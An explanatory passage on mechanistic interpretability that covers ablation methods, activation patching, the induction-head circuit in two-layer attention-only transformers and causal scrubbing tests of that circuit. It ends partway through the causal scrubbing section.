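# Token-copying circuits in transformers and how causal ablation is used to confirm them

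## Attention heads, circuits and what it means to ablate a component

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. One of the best-studied mechanisms in language models copies text from earlier in the input. If a story introduces a "Mrs Quillfeather", a language model that reaches "Mrs" again a page later will give "Quillfeather" a high probability, although the name was almost certainly not in its training data. Much of this copying runs through attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another in a transformer, the network design behind current language models. To find out whether a particular head matters, researchers ablate it, which means they run the model with the head's output removed or replaced and measure how the predictions change. The result depends on what replaces the missing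 output, and a fall in performance supports fewer conclusions than one might expect.

### Tokens, logits and loss

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. At each position in a text it produces one number for every token on the list, the token's logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

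$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A logit difference of 2 between the right answer and a chosen wrong one means the right answer is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

The loss at a position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that assigns the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, while one that assigns equal probability to each of 65,536 tokens has a loss of 11.1 nats.

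### One attention head

The model maintains a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. It begins as an embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and a final matrix converts the last vector into logits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and, at any depth, is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

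Two kinds of layer write to the residual stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position without using information from other positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel and carry information between positions. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so an experimenter can ablate one head by removing its term and leaving the others unchanged. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 5.1 is the second head of the sixth layer.

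Write $x_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$. A head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. It forms a query $W_Q x_t$ at the current position and a key $W_K x_s$ at each position $s$ up to and including the current one, and it compares the query with every key. The result is the attention pattern,

$$A_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

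where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The weights $A_{t,s}$ are positive and sum to one over $s$. The head then adds to the stream at position $t$ the vector

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s .$$

These are the standard formulas. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give them in nearly the same notation in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Like Elhage and colleagues, they leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, reasoning that neighbouring matrices can absorb most of it.

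The matrices work in two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which appears only in the attention pattern and determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

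A head copies when its OV circuit uses a token's vector to raise that same token's logit. Copying is common even in a model with a single attention layer, where Elhage and colleagues classed 10 of the 12 heads as significantly copying, based on a summary statistic that they regard as strong evidence but not proof. However, copying and prediction are crude with only one layer. For example, if a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep" and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay", it improves the prediction of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because its output depends on the attended token and not on the current one. Induction heads overcome part of this limit by using the output of a head in an earlier layer.

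### What counts as a circuit

The word "circuit" also has a wider sense than the two halves of one head. The model's whole computation can be represented as a graph, with components such as heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the language model GPT-2 small fills in a name, defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it more weakly, as components and connections that jointly contribute to a behaviour and can serve as a description of its mechanism.

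Calling a circuit "responsible for" a behaviour suggests that nothing outside the circuit is involved, which circuit studies seldom establish, so weaker wording is safer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, remark that researchers typically claim to have found only a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one. A circuit is also defined relative to a behaviour, which in practice means a collection of prompts, so the same head can belong to the circuit for one collection and not for another.

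### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers most often link copying heads to in-context learning, in which a model predicts better because of material in the prompt, with no change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways of measuring it.

Their own measure is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. This difference was roughly 0.4 nats in fully trained models of very different sizes, which means the models gave the 500th token about one and a half times the probability they gave the 50th, on a geometric average. The researchers call the two positions somewhat arbitrary and report that other choices did not change their conclusions. The measure usefully covers everything a model picks up from context, but it does not isolate any one skill. Because it is a difference, damage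 that worsens early predictions more than late ones also registers as an improvement.

The other measure is accuracy on few-shot tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) give a model ten input-output pairs that demonstrate a task, then an eleventh input, and count how often the model produces the correct output. They average the results over 19 language tasks with 100 prompts each.

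Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that in the larger models, the heads whose removal most reduced few-shot accuracy were not the ones whose removal most reduced the loss difference. A claim that a head "drives in-context learning" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the measure used.

### Ablation as replacement

The idea of a knock-out comes from biology. Geneticists disable a gene to see what changes in the organism, and neuroscientists study what a patient or an animal can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Olsson and colleagues make the comparison with neuroscience, though neural networks are easier to study this way because researchers can run the same input twice, once with the network intact and once with the lesion.

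Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the operation a formal definition. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and let $A(x)$ now stand for the value of some component, such as the vector a head writes. Then $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on $x$ when the component's value is $a$ instead of $A(x)$. Every other component keeps its weights and computes as usual, though later ones now receive altered inputs. The importance of the component is the gap in performance between the altered model and the intact one. There is no option of putting nothing in the component's place, because the later layers need some vector to read, and the three usual ablations differ only in the choice of $a$:

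- Zero ablation sets $a = 0$.
- Mean ablation sets $a = \mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, the component's average over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets $a = A(X')$, the component's value on another input $X'$, drawn at random.

Zero ablation measures how much the model depends on everything the head writes, including any part that is the same on every input. Mean ablation keeps that common part, so it measures how much the model depends on the part that reflects how this input differs from the reference set. In resampling, the head passes on information about the wrong input, and the experiment measures how much the model's answer changes to match it.

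Each choice of replacement value has a drawback. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that an output of zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal to later components. The same paper defends the mean as the best general estimate of a withheld value. But an average of many vectors may be a vector that the head never produces, and its content depends on the reference set. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across that set, as *Interpretability in the Wild* points out. The task in that study depended on a name that occurs twice in the prompt. Averaging over the task's own prompts would have preserved the fact that some name is repeated, so the study averaged over different prompts that lacked this information. A resampled value is one that the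 head does produce, but it may contradict what the rest of the network has computed about the current input.

Li and Janson divide the harm from ablation into two kinds. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later components would have used. Spoofing is the harm the replacement itself causes, either because the model processes the input as if it were a different one or because the mixture of signals is unlike anything in training. Researchers studying a head's importance usually want to know about deletion, but the measured harm includes both.

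To reduce spoofing, they propose a fourth replacement, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage, because the loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under particular constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them. For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 small, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0 percent of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 11.1 percent of that under zero ablation. This suggests that most of the damage the common methods measure on this task is spoofing. The comparison may overstate the spoofing, since a constant tuned by gradient descent may help with the task in ways the original head never did, but the ninefold gap between zero and optimal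 ablation is still hard to dismiss.

### A worked example

Suppose a head directly affects the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, and no later component uses its output. The head adds 2 to the difference on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half. Its contribution is then a constant 3, plus or minus 1 depending on the input.

Zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 2 on the first half of the inputs and by 4 on the second half, an average of 3. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with 3 on every input, which raises the logit difference by 1 on the first half and lowers it by 1 on the second. Random resampling replaces the output with 2 or 4 with equal probability. Half the time the replacement matches the original value and nothing changes; otherwise the logit difference rises or falls by 2. Always taking the replacement from the opposite half changes the logit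 difference by 2 on every input.

| Replacement | Change where the head writes +2 | Change where it writes +4 | Average change | Average size of change | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −4 | −3 | 3 | 10 |
| Mean | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample, at random | 0 or +2 | 0 or −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Resample, from the opposite half | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

These measurements thus give several different values for the same head's importance. A researcher who reported only the column of average changes would wrongly conclude from mean ablation that the head has no effect.

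Ablation methods can disagree completely when the measure is accuracy. If the rest of the model contributes −1 to the logit difference, the intact model scores +1 or +3 and is always right. Under zero ablation it scores −1 on every input and is always wrong. It remains always right under mean ablation, where it scores +2, and under resampling, where it scores +1 or +3. All three ablation results are valid. The model needs the constant 3, or most of it, but adding a fixed number to the logit difference would work equally well, and the head's response to the input doesn't affect which answer gets the higher logit.

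In real networks, zero ablation can make a circuit look either better or worse than other ablation methods do. This is clearest in keep-only tests, where researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else to see how faithfully the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive for this purpose, because the circuit had to include more components before it performed well. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the reverse, with the circuit preserving 33 percent of the model's predictions when the replacement was zero and 3 percent when it was a resampled value. The proposed explanation is that most of what the model writes at a position works against the token it finally predicts, so zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes that opposing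 contribution. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the replacement method is reported with it.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, the experimenter chooses the second input to differ from the first in one respect, instead of drawing it at random as in resampling. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component's output with the saved value, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which ones carry information about the landmark. The two prompts have the same language, grammar and kind of question, so patching components that deal only with those things has no effect. If the second prompt were an Italian version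 of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate the components that handle language instead. Zero ablation cannot make such distinctions, because it disrupts everything the component does.

Values can be copied in either direction between a run on the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a run on the corrupted prompt, which is an altered version. Noising copies a value from the corrupted run into the clean run and shows which components the model needs to keep the behaviour. It is a form of resample ablation in which the replacement value comes from a chosen prompt. Denoising copies a value from the clean run into the corrupted run and shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour. Path patching is a finer variant that changes only selected connections between components.

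Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over plain ablation in most situations. The main difficulty is that patching requires a matched pair of prompts, usually identical except for a few tokens. Li and Janson object that such pairs are difficult or impossible to construct for many behaviours, and that the donor prompt is so similar to the original that the patched value may still contain useful information about it. On the name task, at least, mean ablation seems to be a tolerable substitute, since its ranking of components had a rank correlation of 0.825 with the ranking from matched pairs. Zero ablation seems to be a poor substitute, with a rank correlation of 0.590.

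### Correlation, necessity, sufficiency and computation

The claim that "this head is responsible for that behaviour" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that supports one may provide no evidence about the others.

An attention pattern that matches a behaviour may show only that the head and the behaviour occur together. Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form during the same short period of training in which in-context learning improves sharply. They class this as correlational evidence, because another change in the network could produce both. Attention patterns alone cannot show that a head causes a behaviour. Establishing this requires an intervention.

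A head is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. Zero, mean and resample ablation, like noising, provide evidence about necessity. The behaviour can fail even when the ablated component isn't specific to it. For example, destroying a component that handles grammar will also destroy the model's ability to name the city where the Colosseum stands. If the behaviour survives, the ablated component may still normally contribute to it, because a second component may do the same work or take over when the first one fails.

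Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that a component can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. In the first, component C gives the right output only if A and B both supply the right signal. Noising A breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. In the second, C needs the right signal from only one of them. Denoising A restores the behaviour, so A is sufficient, but noising A does no harm while B still works. A study that patches in only one direction will miss one of these two kinds of component.

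A component may be sufficient to restore a model's answer even if it performs little of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the value copied from the clean run already contains the result of the earlier step.

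*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sets a stricter standard for calling components "necessary" or "sufficient". It argues that if a patch shifts the model's outputs on average, the patched components are one way to control the behaviour, but other sets might work as well. A component is necessary for a particular output only if that output would have been different without it, and an average fall in accuracy does not establish this for any given prompt. The paper still endorses using noising and denoising together as a practical step towards closing this gap, which is a reasonable standard for most published circuits.

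The last and strongest claim is that a component performs a stated computation, for instance that a head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Ablation alone cannot establish this, because many different computations could produce the same loss of performance when removed. Patching narrows the possibilities but can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines patches that change a component's output along a single direction and shows that such a patch can alter the model's answer exactly as intended even though the model does not use that direction to represent the concept. The direction may combine two unrelated ones, the first of which varies with the concept but has no effect downstream, while the second affects the output. To support a claim about computation, an experimenter has to insert the claimed computation into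 the model, for example by replacing a head's attention pattern with the one the stated rule would produce, and measure how much of the original performance remains.

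## The induction head in a two-layer attention-only model

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but by 2021 researchers had made little progress in interpreting them. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained language models with only attention layers. These models had at most two layers, usually with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, and the researchers worked out what the heads do largely from the weights. They discovered and named induction heads in the two-layer models.

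### Copying with one layer

Let $e_s$ be the embedding of the token at position $s$, let $W_U$ be the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, and write $W_{OV}$ for $W_O W_V$. Multiplying out a one-layer model gives its logits at position $t$ as a sum:

$$W_U e_t + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\, W_U W^h_{OV}\, e_s$$

The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only encode which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each of the other terms adds a fixed set of logit changes for one earlier token, scaled by the attention that token receives. A head can therefore learn rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. They found many by searching for the largest entries in the multiplied matrices, though with a vocabulary of about 50,000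 tokens, the table of logit changes for a single head has 2.5 billion entries.

Copying heads learn rules in which the predicted token C is the same as the earlier token A. From the current token B, these heads attend to earlier tokens that often follow B in the training data, and make those tokens more likely to be predicted next. They do not use information about what followed B earlier in the same text.

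One kind of skip-trigram looks like it completes a pattern from the context. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to the earlier whole-name token and make "alph" a more likely next token. But the link between the three tokens is stored in the weights, so this can't work for a name whose pieces the model never learned to associate.

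### Why one layer cannot do induction

A tokeniser may split the surname "Dursley" into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has appeared once in a text and is beginning again, the model sees "D urs ley ... D urs" and should predict "ley". A head at the second "urs" should attend to the earlier "ley" because "urs" came just before it. In a one-layer model, however, the key at "ley" contains only the token and its position, so the head cannot give "ley" a higher score when it follows "urs" than when it follows some other token.

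To predict the token after the second "urs", the model must retrieve the token that followed the first. A head could easily attend from the second "urs" to the first, since those tokens match, but its OV circuit would then read "urs" itself.

Olsson and colleagues later tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key one position earlier, in a proportion learned during training:

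$$k'_s = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_s + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{s-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. The change affects little besides what a key can contain, so the result is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models are limited by what their keys can contain.

### The circuit, step by step

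In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries. In K-composition it changes the keys, and in V-composition it changes the values the later head moves. The induction circuit relies on K-composition. Suppose "D urs ley" first appears at positions 1 to 3, and "D urs" appears again at positions 41 and 42.

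1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 3 attends to position 2 and writes information about "urs" into the residual stream. The stream at position 3 now represents "ley" and also, in a separate set of directions, the fact that "urs" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 42 forms a query from the embedding of the current token, "urs".
3. The induction head's key matrix reads the directions in which the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 3 therefore represents "urs" and matches the query, and the head attends to position 3.
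4. The OV circuit reads the embedding of "ley" at position 3 and raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

The previous-token head does the same at every position, so each key encodes the token one place back. The induction head can therefore apply the same rule to "urs" and "ley" as to any other pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A skip-trigram head needs a separate association for each combination of tokens.

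When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the head still has to attend somewhere, because its attention weights sum to one. It attends to a special token at the start of the text and writes almost nothing. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes this token as a resting position where a head is effectively off. When there is a match, and the other 499 of 500 available positions have equal scores, the matching position needs a score higher by $\ln(9 \times 499)$, or about 8.4, to receive 90 percent of the attention.

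Attention patterns alone show only part of how this circuit works. The induction head's pattern is easy to interpret because the head attends to the token it is about to predict. The previous-token head's pattern shows that it attends one position back, but not that the induction head needs it to find its target. Methods that estimate a token's importance from gradients may also miss this dependence. Elhage and colleagues point out that once nearly all the attention is on one position, a small change to the key barely alters the pattern, so these methods assign little importance to the token before the target, even though it produced the match.

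### The matching term

The same expansion that gives the one-layer logits also gives the induction head's attention scores. After the first layer, the residual stream at position $s$ is

$$x_s = e_s + \sum_h \sum_{r \le s} A^h_{s,r}\, W^h_{OV}\, e_r .$$

The induction head scores position $s$ from position $t$ as $x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and the constant $\sqrt{d}$ is left out. With 12 heads in the first layer, $x_t$ and $x_s$ are each a sum of 13 parts, so the score is a sum of 169 terms, leaving aside position signals and layer normalisation. A one-layer model has only the term that pairs one embedding with another. Induction uses the term that pairs the current token's embedding with the output of the previous-token head:

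$$e_t^\top W_{QK} \sum_{r \le s} A^{\text{prev}}_{s,r}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, e_r \;\approx\; e_t^\top W_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, e_{s-1}$$

The approximation holds because the previous-token head puts most of its attention on $r = s-1$. Elhage and colleagues write the term compactly as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. Its factors have the following meanings:

- $\text{Id}$ is the identity matrix and describes the query side. No information has moved between positions there, so the query represents the current token.
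- $A^{h_{-1}}$ is the attention pattern of the previous-token head and describes the key side. Information has moved forward by one position, so the key at "ley" represents "urs".
- $W = W_E^\top W_{QK} W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, assigns a score to every pair of tokens. Its rows correspond to the current token and its columns to the token before the attended one. For induction, $W$ has to give high scores to pairs of identical tokens.

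Other terms can refine the match. Some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that looks slightly further back than the previous token. Elhage and colleagues presume that this allows a term of the form $A^{h_{-1}} \otimes A^{h_{-2}} \otimes W$, which compares the token before the current one with the token two places before the target. In the example both are "D", so the term would raise the score of "ley" relative to the continuation of another word containing "urs".

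### A second algorithm for the same behaviour

A model can also complete the pattern by copying position information from one token to another. A first-layer head at position 42 attends to the earlier "urs" at position 2 and copies that token's position embedding into the residual stream at position 42. The second-layer head turns the copied "2" into a query for "3", attends there and copies "ley". This is Q-composition, because the first head's output changes the second head's query. Adding one to a position is easy if the embedding consists of sines and cosines, because rotating the pair $(\cos \alpha n, \sin \alpha n)$ by the angle $\alpha$ gives $(\cos \alpha(n+1), \sin \alpha(n+1))$. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread includes exercises in which readers write out weight matrices for both algorithms by hand.

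The second algorithm needs position embeddings that a head can move from one token to another. GPT-2 makes this possible by adding them to the residual stream. The models of Elhage and colleagues add them only to the inputs of the queries and keys, so they never enter the OV circuit. Rotary position encoding, a common method that rotates queries and keys according to position, also keeps positional information out of the stream. A model could in principle compute positions and store them in the stream, but the post *induction heads illustrated* reported no known evidence that any model had built induction heads this way.

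Ablating the first-layer head at one position at a time could distinguish the two circuits, because the K-composition circuit depends on the head's output at "ley" and the position-based circuit depends on its output at the second "urs". Ablating the head at every position would not distinguish them, because it would stop either circuit from working.

### Measuring composition

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For K-composition between a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$, the measure is

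$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} \rVert_F \, \lVert W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is zero if $h_1$ writes only in directions that the keys of $h_2$ ignore, and it grows as the two sets of directions overlap. Since random matrices overlap somewhat by chance, the researchers subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs of heads scored below that baseline.

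The published diagram was strikingly simple. It showed no significant Q- or V-composition, and K-composition only between one first-layer head, the previous-token head, and a few second-layer heads, all of them induction heads. The diagram was wrong, as the researchers later announced in a correction. To save time, their software had changed the order in which it multiplied the matrices. This is legitimate for eigenvalues, because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero ones, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, with

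$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the product $AB$ is zero everywhere and has norm 0, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1.

The software had accidentally measured how much a head builds its query from the same directions that the earlier head moves information into. An induction head has to do this to compare "urs" with "urs", so the faulty measure picked out the induction circuit and hid other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still shows the link with the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads use the output of another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

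The four-step account is incomplete even for the model it was based on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had already allowed for more complicated induction heads. Later, *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* reported one in a two-layer attention-only model. It combines with a head that averages over roughly the last four or five tokens, which helps the model continue repeated sequences of two to five tokens. Saanum (2025) reports that some induction heads use the tokens before a match to pick out the continuations that are predictive.

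### Testing for copying and matching

A large composition score shows that one head reads another's output, but not how it uses that output. The proposed mechanism also predicts two properties of the weights. The full OV matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ should map each token to itself, so that attending to "ley" raises the logit for "ley", and the matching matrix $W$ should pair each token with itself.

Elhage and colleagues checked both predictions with eigenvalues. If $Mv = \lambda v$ for an OV matrix $M$ and a positive number $\lambda$, then $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens that raises its own logits when the head attends to it. The tokens might be plural words, or several spellings of one word. A matrix that copies in general should have mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix should have as many negative as positive ones, and many complex ones. The ratio $\sum_i \lambda_i /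 \sum_i |\lambda_i|$ summarizes this. It is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and close to 0 for a typical random matrix. Although the matrix is large, the calculation takes little compute. Everything a head moves passes through 64 dimensions, so reordering the product gives a 64-by-64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

This test, which produced the count of copying heads in the one-layer model, has a known loophole:

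$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $M$ are 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. A matrix's eigenvalues and its diagonal entries have the same sum, so positive eigenvalues guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, though individual tokens may not. In the one-layer model, the researchers also checked the diagonal directly and inspected the largest entries by hand, and both checks agreed with the eigenvalue test.

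In the two-layer model, every induction head scored near the extreme on both copying and matching. The researchers considered whether the matching result was circular, because they had selected these heads for their K-composition. But a composition score measures only the size of a matrix product. A head could read strongly from the previous-token head and use the information to avoid matches, or for something unrelated, and then the eigenvalues would not be positive. The matching result is therefore a test of the mechanism, though it shows what the weights are suited to do and doesn't measure how much the circuit improves the model's predictions.

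### Repeated random tokens

The researchers first noticed the heads' behaviour on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where head 1.8, for example, helps predict the later pieces of "Dursley" and "Potters". Ordinary text is weak evidence, since a head might attend to "ley" because it is a plausible ending in general, as the copying heads of a one-layer model do.

To rule this out, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Repetition is the only pattern in such a text, so no predictor can do better than a uniform guess on the first pass. From the second pass on, a model that recognises the repetition can predict almost every token. The induction heads attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one, as the account predicts, although the model had presumably never seen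 text like this in training.

The researchers examined value-weighted attention patterns, multiplying each attention weight by the norm of the value vector at that position. This shows how much a head moves from each position and gives less weight to attention that rests on the start token.

Testing heads on repeated sequences of random tokens later became the standard way to identify induction heads. When Olsson and colleagues linked these heads to in-context learning in larger models, they defined them by their behaviour on this test, because analysing weights is much harder once MLPs are present. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention, on these sequences, to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. A high score shows where a head attends, but not whether a previous-token head or some other mechanism produces that attention.

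### Ablating paths by their length

Composition scores compare heads two at a time, so many weak connections could still add up to something important. Elhage and colleagues were particularly concerned about V-composition. When a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved, the pair acts as a "virtual" attention head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. For instance, two previous-token heads together form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. With 12 heads in each layer, there are 144 such pairs.

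The virtual heads appear as separate terms when one multiplies out the two-layer model's logits. The term of order zero is the direct path from the current token to the logits. The 24 terms of order one each pass through the OV circuit of a single head, and the 144 terms of order two pass through a pair. None of the second-order terms exists as a separate activation that an experimenter could set to zero. The researchers removed them by running the model repeatedly on the same text and feeding saved outputs back in:

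| Run | Attention patterns | What each head adds to the stream | Paths that reach the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computed normally and recorded | Its normal output | All |
| 2 | Fixed to those of run 1 | Zero | Direct path only |
| 3 | Fixed to those of run 1 | The output it computed in run 2 | Direct path and single heads |
| 4 | Fixed to those of run 1 | The output it computed in run 3 | All |

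In run 2, every head still computes an output, which the researchers save before replacing it with zero. Since no head has added anything to the stream, each saved output depends only on the token embeddings. Adding these outputs back in run 3 restores only the contributions of single heads. During run 3, the second-layer heads read a stream that contains first-layer outputs, so their newly computed outputs include the virtual heads, and run 4 reproduces the intact model. The drop in loss from run 2 to run 3 is the contribution of the single heads, and the further drop from run 3 to run 4 is that of all the virtual heads together.

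The second drop was small, so the researchers concluded that virtual heads matter little in this model, even collectively, and that it is better to focus on the direct path and the single heads. When they divided the single-head terms by layer, they found that the second layer merited the most focus. They cautioned that virtual heads might matter more in larger models, where the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with depth.

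The experiment cannot show that K-composition is unimportant, because fixing the attention patterns preserves its effect. The patterns recorded in run 1 already depend on the previous-token head's output. In run 3 the induction head therefore still attends to "ley", even though its saved output was computed from a stream without the previous-token head's output. The improvement counts as a contribution of the second layer alone, although the induction head could not have found "ley" without the previous-token head. For the same reason, the small first-layer contribution does not mean the model could work without its first layer.

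Testing K-composition requires the opposite intervention, which leaves the values intact and replaces the information that reaches the induction head's queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues noted that variants of their method could do this. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied such interventions to another two-layer model, along with a similar restriction on the values, and found that the simple account recovered only 35 percent of the loss reduction that the induction heads provide.

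## Testing the full induction explanation by causal scrubbing

The figure of 35 percent comes from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Its *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a general method its researchers developed for testing explanations of neural networks. An ordinary ablation removes a part that supposedly matters and checks that performance falls. In causal scrubbing, researchers specify which inputs to each part of the model matter, then replace everything else at once with values from other texts. Performance should hold up if the explanation is right.

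A hypothesis can also specify what a part computes. Suppose one part of a network is thought to check whether a number is greater than 3. The researchers may then replace that part's value on an input of 5 with its value on an input of 8, because both inputs pass the check, but not with its value on an input of 2, which fails it. The full algorithm works backwards from the output and at each step chooses at random among all the replacements the hypothesis permits. Redwood Research preferred resampled values to zeros or means because the claim being tested is only that a part's output carries no relevant information about this particular input.

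The induction tests used a simpler form of the method. The hypotheses specified which paths carry relevant information but not what any part computes, so each test amounted to resample ablation of every path outside the hypothesis. The researchers gave each path its own copy of the components it runs through, so an induction head could receive keys from the original text and queries from another. All replacement values for a given example came from one other text, and the pairing stayed the same in every experiment, which made the results easier to compare.

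### The model and the baseline

The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Position information enters only the queries and keys, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues. The researchers used the attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

They measured the loss on ordinary web text, but only where the current token was on a list of tokens after which induction tends to help. To draw up the list, they compared two simple predictors of whether token B follows token A. One uses only $p_0$, the frequency with which B follows A in the whole corpus. The other adjusts this frequency for what has happened so far in the text:

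$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta\,(m-n)$$

Here $m$ is the number of times B has already followed A in the text, $n$ is the number of times another token has, and $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A token A went on the list if the adjustment lowered the average loss after A by more than a small margin. The filter ignores which token actually comes next, so the sample includes places where induction predicts the wrong token. Redwood Research wanted to explain what determines when the model uses induction as well as how it carries it out. The same hypotheses score lower on unfiltered text.

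The intact model had an average loss of 0.160 on this sample. When the two induction heads ran on another text and everything else ran on the right one, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the benefit that an explanation of these heads has to account for. If $L$ is the loss of a scrubbed model, its score is

$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}.$$

A score of 35 percent therefore corresponds to a loss of $0.213 - 0.35 \times 0.053$, or about 0.194. Each percentage point of the score is a difference in loss of only about 0.0005. If the losses are in nats, ablating both heads lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token only from 85 to 81 percent.

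### The textbook circuit in parts

In the standard circuit, an induction head's values and queries come directly from the token embeddings, and its keys come from the previous-token head. The researchers tested these three claims separately before combining them.

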